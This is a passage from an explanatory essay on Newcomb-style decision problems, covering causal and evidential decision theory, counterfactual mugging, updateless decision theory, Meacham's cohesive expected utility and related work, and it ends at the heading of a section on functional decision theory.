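The principle does help CDT elsewhere. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus case, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him there. As soon as the man decides on one city, he has reason to think the other is safer. In Reed Richter's 1986 version, the man stands halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. Under CDT he turns round whenever he becomes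 confident of where he is heading, and he wastes four hours this way before he has to choose a city to escape the jackals. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

### When a theory recommends itself

The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can apply the theory to that choice. A theory is self-recommending, given an agent's present beliefs and values, if it ranks no other way of acting above the way its followers act.

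Some failures of this test are harmless. Meacham describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to drink if she goes. EDT ranks going and staying sober highest, yet it recommends that she stay home because she may not keep to the plan. Meacham therefore excludes agents who expect to depart from the theory, lose information or change their values.

Even then, neither theory passes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, EDT ranks always leaving the $1,000 above what its followers do. In Eve's case, CDT ranks stopping after a hundred pieces above accepting them all, which is what its followers do. If the agents can bind themselves, both theories pass, because followers of each theory will bind themselves to a plan it ranks highest.

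A theory can pass the test even if agents who follow it do poorly. When the forecast precedes the agent's birth, no plan the agent adopts can affect it, so CDT ranks taking both boxes highest. CDT then recommends itself, although the agent will usually leave with $1,000.

### Meacham's objections to the principle

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, partly because it resembles another excuse. If the man in Death in Damascus had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, he could toss it to choose a city and would have a 50% chance of survival. Some defenders of CDT have answered the case this way. But a man with such a coin faces a different problem from a man who will almost certainly die whatever he does. Likewise, Eve with a way to bind herself faces a different problem from Eve without one, so saying that she would be all right if she could bind herself is only saying that she would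 be all right in another situation. Omniscience would also help her, but nobody thinks a theory's bad advice to ignorant people is excusable because they aren't omniscient.

Meacham's other objection answers a possible defence, that being unable to bind oneself is a misfortune, like being poor, and that a decision theory is not to blame for an agent's misfortunes. He accepts that a theory is not to blame for a bad result that *no* rule could avoid without binding, but some rules do avoid these disasters. A rule that tells Eve to do whatever she would have bound herself to do keeps her in Eden with the same options she started with. Gauthier had proposed one rule of this general kind, and Meacham proposes another, cohesive decision theory. Meacham concedes that such rules also have odd consequences, so one of the standard theories may still be the best available, even though Eve's expulsion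 counts against it.

### Two forecasts, one before the lawyer and one after

CDT's advice about binding depends on when the predictor makes the forecast and when the agent can first bind itself, and the forecast made before birth is an extreme case of this.

Suppose an agent learns on Wednesday that it will face two pairs of boxes on Sunday, each with the usual sums. For the first pair, a predictor studied the agent on Monday and has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. For the second, another predictor will study the agent on Friday. Both predictors are 90% accurate. The agent can give a lawyer irrevocable instructions about both pairs, but only on Wednesday.

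A follower of CDT tells the lawyer to take both of Monday's boxes, because the instructions can't change what is in them and taking both is worth $1,000 more. For Friday's boxes, the instruction is to take only the opaque one, because giving it will help to cause the forecast. The table shows what different kinds of agents will average, given the predictors' accuracy.

| | Monday's boxes | Friday's boxes | Average total |
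|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT who can't bind itself | Both: $101,000 | Both: $101,000 | $202,000 |
| Follower of CDT who binds itself on Wednesday | Both: $101,000 | One: $900,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Agent that takes one box from each pair | One: $900,000 | One: $900,000 | $1,800,000 |

The two pairs differ only in their dates. If the lawyer had been available the previous Sunday, CDT would have recommended taking one box from each pair. EDT recommends this even on Wednesday, because the agent's instructions are evidence of what the first predictor forecast on Monday.

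Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, make the same point with a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth. CDT recommends taking both boxes at every later moment. A causal theorist who calls a policy ex ante optimal therefore has to say from which moment she is judging it. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by judging policies as EDT does.

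A causal theorist can defend the different instructions because they affect Friday's forecast but can't affect Monday's, and under CDT an agent should care about exactly that difference. But she can't claim that an agent that follows CDT and can bind itself will get every benefit of being predictable. Such an agent gains only from predictors that its commitment can still influence.

### A decision that causes both the forecast and the act

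Some philosophers think causal reasoning recommends taking only one box even when the agent has made no binding commitment. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, reports that he had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976 and had accepted the reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. He now finds that reply "self-pitying".

Spohn's argument depends on distinguishing a decision, a state of mind that includes an intention, from the act it later causes. Decision theorists usually treat the two as one event, which comes after the forecast. In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, the prize is $10,000 and a machine reads the person's intentions. If the person decides before midnight to drink, that decision causes both the prize, because the machine detects it, and the drinking the next day. The drinking itself doesn't cause the prize. Because $10,000 is worth far more to the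 person than a few hours' illness, CDT favours deciding to drink.

Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure. If the agent's decision comes before the forecast, it can cause both the forecast and the later act. CDT then values the two decisions just as EDT values the two acts, so it favours deciding to take one box. But the probabilities CDT uses here describe what the decision causes, and no effect comes before its cause.

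The philosopher Ellery Eells had already argued in 1982 that something must cause both the agent's behaviour and the forecast. In Eells's account, this common cause comes before the decision and influences it too. The decision then has no effect on the forecast, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause.

He illustrates the difference by changing the familiar case in which one condition causes both smoking and cancer. In his version, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. Spohn still counts himself a causal theorist because he takes a correlation into account only when the agent's own decision produces it. In the familiar case he recommends smoking, as other causal theorists do.

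The difficulty is that an agent may first hear of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in place, whereas the scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for a decision before midnight. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Similarly, most people already have an answer to whether there are polar bears in Africa, even though they have never thought about it. Spohn admits that this suggestion may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and come to a quite different conclusion.

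Spohn partly guards against this objection, because on his definition someone who has really decided also refuses to reconsider. But that makes the argument less useful to an agent who is still making up its mind at the boxes. Such an agent had not decided when the predictor studied it, so its decision now can't have caused the forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn has shown that a decision can serve the same purpose as the lawyer, but only if the agent makes it before the predictor studies the agent. The argument therefore also fails against the predictor who uses DNA at birth, since a newborn has decided nothing.

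*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

### An agent that may be the simulation

Another causal argument for taking one box lets the agent decide at the last minute, but relies on the agent's uncertainty about who they are. Suppose the predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent in enough detail that the simulation has the same thoughts. Then someone who seems to be standing in front of the boxes can't tell whether they are the real agent or the simulation. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson both discussed this possibility in the mid-2000s.

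If the one deciding is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. Cooper and colleagues calculate the advantage of one box for an agent that thinks the two possibilities equally likely:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box. It would do so even at far less than equal credence, as long as the agent's probability of being the simulation exceeded 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

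The calculation assumes that the simulation cares how much money the real agent gets, even though the simulation will presumably end soon after it chooses. If the simulation didn't care, Neal says, it should choose as though it were the real agent, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and who can't rule out being the real agent.

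On this argument, the date of the forecast no longer matters, because the agent may be inside the simulation no matter when the predictor runs it. The argument also extends to transparent boxes. If the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing the million, an agent that sees the million may be the simulated one. Under CDT, the agent should then leave the $1,000, as if it had committed itself beforehand.

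### A predictor who is right three times in four

A less accurate predictor makes the agent's beliefs harder to settle. Cooper and colleagues consider one who is 75% accurate and imagine that he tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box with probability 0.5. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. Ex ante, taking one box is therefore worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000.

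The agent must judge how likely it is to be the simulation. This question has the same form as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she must say how likely each result is. "Halfers" hold that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, since it would face the boxes either way. They give tails a probability of 1/2 and divide that equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count the agents who might be deciding, one on heads and two on tails, so they put the probability at 1/3.

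Both answers lead CDT to recommend taking only one box when the prize is $1 million, but they can lead to different recommendations when the prize is smaller. The table compares the original prize with one of $2,500. The other box holds $1,000 in both cases.

| | Probability of being the simulation | One box's advantage, $1,000,000 prize | One box's advantage, $2,500 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |
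| CDT with thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |
| Ex ante comparison | – | $499,000 | $250 |

With the smaller prize, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes, although taking one is the better policy, while a thirder who follows CDT takes one. Whatever the prize, the ex ante advantage of taking one box is one and a half times the advantage the thirder calculates, because on average one and a half agents face the boxes, counting simulations. Thirding therefore makes CDT agree with the ex ante comparison here for any prize.

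### How far the method extends

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that a general form of thirding makes CDT compatible with the ex ante optimal policy when every correlation comes from exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same can be done for Newcomb-like problems in general. They use a dependence function, which maps the probability that the agent chooses an act to the probability that the other party chooses its own act. For the predictor who is 75% accurate, the function is a straight line, along which the chance of a full box rises from 0.25 if the agent is certain to two-box to 0.75 if the agent is certain to one-box.

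If the dependence function is a polynomial of a particular kind, they prove that an exact model with simulations exists. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

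1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea on each of the two occasions and then, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Since there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, a thirder in Dorothea's position gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. Given that belief, CDT allows the ex ante optimal policy.

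When no exact model exists but the dependence function is continuous, there is still a series of models that get ever closer to the real problem, and their CDT policies approach the ex ante optimal ones. If the function is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can assign the agent's beliefs directly, without including any simulations in the model. CDT then allows every ex ante optimal policy.

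The method can fail if the function has a jump. For example, if a predictor fills the box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box, the chance of a full box jumps from 0 to 1 as the agent's probability of one-boxing passes one half. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable theory of where the agent might be makes CDT compatible with the ex ante optimal policy. They also assume that the other parties' acts at different times are independent once their policies are fixed, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

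The proofs show that CDT allows the best policy, but not that CDT requires it. Neal describes a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. If an agent expects the other copies to take both boxes, it knows its own choice won't change the majority. Taking one box then gains it nothing if it is a simulation and costs it $1,000 if it is real, so CDT recommends taking both. If every copy reasons this way, the real agent gets $1,000.

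If the copies instead expect one another to take one box nearly always, CDT supports a much better policy. Neal calculates that each should take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. The real agent then averages eight cents more than $1 million, because it sometimes takes the extra $1,000 and the simulations take both boxes so rarely that a majority of them hardly ever does. CDT allows both this policy and the one that earns $1,000, and it gives the agent no way to determine which one the other copies are following.

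### Whether the answer depends on how the predictor works

In the August 2026 paper, Neal argues that the right choice depends on the predictor's method. A moderately accurate predictor could rely on what similar people chose in the past. Neal imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers, where the predictor reaches 80% accuracy from information such as church membership, library loans or bowling scores. An agent there doesn't know which of these facts the predictor uses or how they relate to the agent's choice. Whatever the connection, the choice doesn't affect the forecast, so Neal thinks the agent should take both boxes.

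Neal supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population. The predictor fills all the opaque boxes if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. The agent knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first considers these equally likely. If it sees itself as typical and takes one box, its probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

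(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Under EDT, one box is therefore worth $800,000 and both are worth $201,000, the same as with an ordinary predictor who is 80% accurate. But either everyone in the population finds the million or nobody does, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. Neal concludes that the argument from winnings fails here. A follower of EDT can reply that if there were many such populations, half of each kind, one-boxers would still be richer on average, because most of them would be in populations where the boxes were full. The example makes the causal theorist's comparison easier to see, but it doesn't show that a one-boxer has to adopt it.

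Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy, by contrast, would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, because a choice may depend on a memory that happens to surface or a pencil that breaks during a calculation. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious and unable to tell that it isn't the real person, so CDT recommends taking one box. On this account, people who want to take one box against a nearly infallible predictor are right, but their intuition is not evidence for EDT.

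Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human so closely, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy, but Neal treats its choice as a separate problem, which may have a different answer. If a simulation had no conscious experience, a person would know they weren't a simulation. Neal would then treat the predictor like one who uses categories, and take both boxes.

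Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might not need a literal simulation. If an agent should identify with things based only on how they behave, it might think it could be the prediction, just because the prediction will match its act. They disagree with Neal about a predictor who reaches 75% accuracy from bowling scores. Neal would take both boxes, while under their approach the agent would give itself a 1/3 chance of being a simulation that it knows nobody ran. That is hard to accept as a belief about where one is, even if it leads to the better policy. The suggestion is also more plausible for a forecast that always matches the agent's act than for one that is wrong a quarter of the time.

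## From 2009: updateless decision theory

An agent that can't bind itself, made no decision before the forecast and is sure it isn't a simulation has no causal reason to take only one box. It can still work out what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able to, and do that. Contributors to an online forum developed this idea into updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An agent that follows UDT doesn't need a lawyer to bind it, an earlier resolution or a warning that a predictor is coming.

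Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006), a book on how choice can exist in a mechanical universe, already contained part of the idea. Drescher defends cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also right for another who reasons the same way, so one player's cooperation can imply the other's without causing it. The book also has a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued that acting for a goal makes sense even if the future is already fixed, because what matters is what would be true if one acted differently.

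### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted a harder case, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started the month before. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin fell tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had fallen heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Omega will never return, and nothing else depends on what the agent does.

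After the toss, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $0 and a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The agent first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money, so it had no chance to commit itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay.

Omega doesn't need to be infallible. If its accuracy is R, a policy of paying averages 5,000R − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing averages 5,000(1 − R). Paying is the better policy when R exceeds 0.505. This is the readability condition again, with B = $10,000 and c = $100.

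The hitchhiker who has reached home and the agent who sees the million have each already benefited because a predictor expected them to follow through. The agent facing Omega has received nothing and never will. By Gauthier's 1994 test, it should refuse, because it would now be $100 better off if it had never been willing to pay. Nesov also specified that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent cannot suppose that a counterpart in a parallel world gets the $10,000.

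CDT and EDT both recommend agreeing in advance to pay, but they stop recommending it at different times. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this change by supposing that Omega scans the agent at some point to simulate it later.

| | Asked before the scan | Asked after the scan, before learning the result | Asked after learning it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Agrees to pay | Refuses | Refuses |
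| EDT | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay | Refuses |
| UDT | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay | Pays |

After the scan, a follower of CDT can no longer influence the simulation, but a follower of EDT still regards her choice as evidence of what the simulation will do. She stops caring about that only when she learns that the coin fell tails.

### What a program should return

In August 2009, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a general rule that recommends paying. The post did not yet use the name UDT.

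Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output. If S returns Y on input X, every program that runs S or something logically equivalent to it on X also gets Y. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that contains S as a component. The predictor is another part of that program. S's output determines what the agent does and, to the extent that the predictor is accurate, what the predictor forecasts.

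S starts with probabilities for the programs that might describe its world and a utility for each way they might run. It estimates how they would run for each output it could return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never eliminates possible worlds by Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities on new evidence. This usually makes no difference. A world that never gives S the input X, and doesn't depend logically on its answer to X, will run the same way whatever S returns, so it doesn't affect the choice. But in counterfactual mugging, the world where the coin fell heads does depend on S's answer, because Omega uses a forecast of that answer there. The $10,000 therefore still counts in S's choice after S knows that the coin fell tails.

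An agent that follows this rule can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the program gives a probability that the ball will be red. A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, the best answer for the next draw is 4/9, the same answer an ordinary Bayesian would give. The program finds it by choosing the answer to that history that would score best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

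Dai left some large problems open. A program can't work out every logical consequence of its output, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would assign probabilities to them. No one has fully explained how it should work, and LessWrong's page still describes uncertainty about logic as lacking a proper formal theory. Dai also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

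### From single outputs to whole policies

In Dai's first version, an agent picked the best output for the input it had received. Early in 2010, Dai found a case where this fails. Omega copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it would imply that copy 2 also chooses A, they get nothing. If it would imply that copy 2 chooses B, then by the same reasoning choosing B would imply that copy 2 chooses A, and the two options look equally good. Copy 1 might then break the tie by choosing A. But copy 2 runs the same program, so it breaks the tie the same way and also chooses A.

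They succeed if each begins by comparing complete policies:

| Policy | Result for each copy |
|---|---|
| Number 1 takes A, number 2 takes A | $0 |
| Number 1 takes A, number 2 takes B | $10 |
| Number 1 takes B, number 2 takes A | $10 |
| Number 1 takes B, number 2 takes B | $0 |

There is still a tie, but it is now between policies. Both copies select the same one, say the policy in the second row, and each then does what that policy prescribes for its own number.

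The original version can also fail because the agent expects itself to choose badly. LessWrong's page describes an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently on the other result. Suppose it treats its choice on the other result as independent of its current choice, and assigns probability r to that other choice being $10. Choosing $10 is then worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so it chooses $10 whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that compares whole policies chooses "$20 on either result", which is worth $20.

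McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised version formally. As a procedure, it runs as follows:

1. List every policy f that the agent could follow.
2. Score each policy by its expected utility under the agent's prior beliefs: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history.
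3. Take the policy with the highest score, f\*. On observing X, do f\*(X).

The agent can complete the first two steps before it observes anything. As McAllister notes, if it remembers which policy was best, it never has to calculate expected utility again.

### The procedure at work

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees either a full box or an empty one, so there are four policies. Suppose the predictor forecasts with 99% accuracy what the agent would do on seeing the million.

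| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

UDT selects the policy in the top row, which is to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million and take it after seeing an empty box. Refusing the $1,000 when the box is empty would not improve the forecast. Agents that follow CDT or EDT use the policy in the third row and average $979,010 less.

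Parfit's hitchhiker chooses whether to pay the driver once he is home. If the rescue is worth $1 million to him, the reward is $1,000 and the driver is 99% accurate, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. A policy of keeping the money has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. UDT therefore recommends paying, although he is already safe. It also recommends handing over the $100 in counterfactual mugging.

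### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham reached a very similar rule independently, in the paper that rejected the Binding Principle. Meacham begins with comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. He defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS as

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

The sum runs over possible worlds wᵢ. The term ic(wᵢ : CS) is the agent's initial credence, or degree of belief, in wᵢ on the supposition that it follows CS, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility it initially gave that world. The agent should always do what the strategy with the highest score prescribes.

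Like UDT, this rule ranks whole policies by beliefs the agent held before it made its observations. Meacham stresses that the agent doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan. The agent still uses what it has learned, because its present beliefs help define its decision problem, and the policy may prescribe different acts for different problems.

The two rules differ in how they connect a policy to its results. Dai considers what follows logically if a program returns certain outputs. Meacham's formula leaves open which kind of supposition to use, so his rule has an evidential version and a causal one. The causal version still recommends taking both boxes when the forecast was made before the agent's birth, while Dai's rule recommends taking one box whenever the forecast depends logically on what the agent's program returns.

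Meacham's formula also uses the agent's initial utilities, so an agent whose values had changed would still act on the old ones. He offers a variant that uses the agent's current utilities and replaces its initial credences with its current best estimate of what they were.

Oddly, the rule implies that the alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should go to the bar, because the best policy is to go and stay sober. The rule scores policies as if the agent will follow them perfectly, so it works poorly for an agent that won't.

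### Choosing a policy and setting aside observations

Unlike CDT and EDT, UDT evaluates policies instead of acts, and it doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. Writers often treat these two differences as one, but MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate them in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule, which in a problem with a single decision is its policy. An arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, because the predictor studies how the agent chooses. In the transparent version, an arrow also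 runs from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing.

Write do(...) for an intervention that sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. With U for the payoff, CDT scores an act d by

E[U | do(Decision = d), observations]

and EDT uses the same expression without the do. An updateless form of CDT instead scores a rule r by

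E[U | do(Rule = r)]

Changing the decision by intervention leaves the prediction alone. Changing the rule alters both.

A causal theorist who sees the million leaves the $1,000 only if she adopts both changes. If she evaluates policies but still conditions on what she sees, the million is there under every policy, so the policy of taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If she ignores what she sees but still evaluates acts, her problem is the same as with an opaque box, where taking both is also worth $1,000 more.

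| | Conditions on seeing the million | Does not condition on it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates acts | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Evaluates policies | Two boxes | One box |

MacDermott and colleagues call the two changes together "updatelessness" and show that it is independent of the dispute between causal and evidential theories. Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same source code.

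| | Opaque box | Million in view | Against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT defects against the twin because a physical change to one player's rule would not change the other's. Ignoring observations doesn't help, since neither player has observed anything. An agent that follows Dai's rule cooperates, because one program's output determines what both players do.

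MacDermott and colleagues prefer to classify Dai's theory as causal, with logical consequences in place of physical effects. LessWrong describes it as closer to EDT. UDT has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to say which description is right.

The row for updateless CDT also depends on the arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction. If there is no such arrow, as when a predictor relies on DNA taken at birth, updateless CDT also recommends taking both boxes.

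### Imposing a decision theory on a population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026), Sjölander measures the value of that arrow. He objects that decision theorists claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He uses structural equation models, a standard tool in statistics, in which each variable is a function of its causes and an independent random term. An agent is a particular set of values for the random terms. The model includes the agent's decision theory as a variable and distinguishes what the agent believes from what is true.

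Sjölander scores a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker could impose it on everyone, perhaps through education. Greene had proposed a similar experiment, and Sjölander's model gives a formula for its result. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-box forecast rises when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. If EDT recommends one box, imposing CDT gains each agent $1,000 and costs it Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT scores higher when

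Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

This is the readability condition with p − q restricted to the difference that the decision theory itself causes. The restriction matters because Δ can't be inferred from a predictor's record. A predictor might do very well using age, sex and education, but imposing a new theory on adults would not change any of these. Δ would then be zero, and imposing CDT would leave everyone $1,000 richer than imposing EDT. If the predictor uses eye movements or neural activity that the theory affects, Δ could be close to 1.

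Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises its own expected payoff instead of the population's average. In a group where smoking benefits some people and harms others, it recommends smoking only to those who benefit. In Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes and scores the same as CDT, assuming that theories recommending the same act lead to the same forecasts.

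The paper doesn't discuss updateless theories or transparent boxes. But on the same assumption, its opaque-box result applies to any theory that has everyone take the same number of boxes, so an updateless theory that recommends one box would score the same as EDT. The score, like Greene's experiment, ranks theories rather than acts.

### Why pay once the coin has fallen?

The main objection to UDT is that the agent ignores some of what it knows. An agent facing Omega knows that the coin fell tails, so it knows that it won't get the $10,000. Schwarz makes the same point about transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

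In the discussion under Nesov's post, one reader imagined the coin falling the other way and Omega announcing that it would have given the agent $10,000 if the agent had been someone who pays. The agent would then wish it had been someone who pays, which means paying when the coin falls tails. Gauthier argued the same way about the toxin puzzle, and Parfit's answer, that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts, applies here too.

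Another reader offered an everyday parallel. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people would feel they owe Bob $100, even though they now know the ticket was worthless. But others pointed out that repaying Bob preserves a friendship and encourages him to do it again, and that Bob hadn't made the prize conditional on being repaid. Bob is also $100 out of pocket, whereas Omega has lost nothing.

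According to LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often made such offers. That is plausible, but people who regularly met Omega would have real winnings to weigh against their losses. Nesov specified a single meeting to rule this out.

An agent that sees about a 1% chance that it is Omega's simulation has enough ordinary causal reason to pay, and the same kind of reasoning supports taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But under UDT, even an agent that is certain it is real should pay, and the objection is about that agent.

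*Another attempt to explain UDT* defends the payment directly. It argues that the agent's decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world, that the two have equal weight, and that learning which one the agent is in doesn't change those weights because the theory is updateless. This explains clearly what the theory recommends, but it doesn't answer the objector's question of why the weights should stay equal after the agent has seen the coin.

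Meacham answers the same complaint about cohesive decision theory more carefully. A critic who asks why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences, instead of its current ones, may be assuming that reasonable acts are those with the highest expected utility by current credences. That is the standard theory, so the critic would be assuming what they need to prove. If the critic is only asking for evidence, Meacham replies that intuitively correct advice is evidence for a decision rule, and that his rule gives such advice in cases like Eve's.

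This shows that the objection doesn't refute UDT, but also that the case for UDT depends on which examples one considers. Eve's expulsion is a disaster she brings on herself, so a rule that prevents it is obviously attractive. But paying Omega is a certain loss that benefits nobody, and Nesov himself wrote that it seems "absurd" from the agent's position.

In return, UDT offers consistency over time. A follower of CDT or EDT who heard about Omega's game early enough would pay up to $4,950 for a contract forcing her to hand over the $100. A follower of UDT would hand it over without a contract. This is an advantage for agents that expect to meet predictors and can't always arrange to be bound. It is a weaker reason to pay for an agent that never expected the game and asks only what to do now.

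*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping UDT's recommendations but not treating them as decision theory. On this view, the agent pays out of something like cooperation with its past self. That fits the hitchhiker well, since he made a promise in the desert and needed to keep it, but it fits counterfactual mugging less well, because the agent's past self had never heard of Omega and had not asked the agent to pay.

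### Which prior counts

UDT ranks policies by the agent's prior beliefs, so its advice depends on how much those beliefs already include. A reader of Nesov's post showed this by inventing No-mega, an equally trustworthy being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and the agent must choose its policy before opening it. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so refusing is better when p is above about 0.33.

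Some readers answered that No-mega is irrelevant once Omega has appeared, because the agent then knows which of them it has met. But if the agent may use that knowledge, the objector can ask why it may not also use its knowledge that the coin fell tails. Others replied that for every being who punishes payers, one can imagine another who rewards them, so these possibilities roughly cancel out. That might be true, but it is an assumption about the prior and does not follow from UDT.

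The figure of $4,950 is calculated for an agent that knows that Omega exists and how the game works, but not how the coin fell. Nesov's agent is never in that position, because it learns the rules and the result together. A defender of UDT who uses the figure to recommend paying therefore has to construct a prior that the agent never held.

Meacham considers several candidates for the initial credences in his own formula. He prefers what he calls ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether these would be the same for everyone. Another candidate is the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. A third is the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds this arbitrary and asks why its first beliefs should matter more than its last.

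For an artificial agent, another candidate for the prior is its creator's beliefs when writing the program. This would follow from a commenter's suggestion on Dai's post that a program should return whatever its creator would have written for the input it receives, given enough time to list the best output for every possible input. This fixes the prior's date, but a program written a day later by a better-informed creator might act differently in the same situation.

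Choosing a prior is even harder when mathematical facts are involved. Suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so paying looks like the better policy, but an agent that can calculate it instantly was never uncertain and may see no reason to pay. The two agents have the same evidence about the world, so a defender of UDT also has to decide which calculations an agent should treat as already done when it forms its prior.

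## From 2017: functional decision theory and its critics

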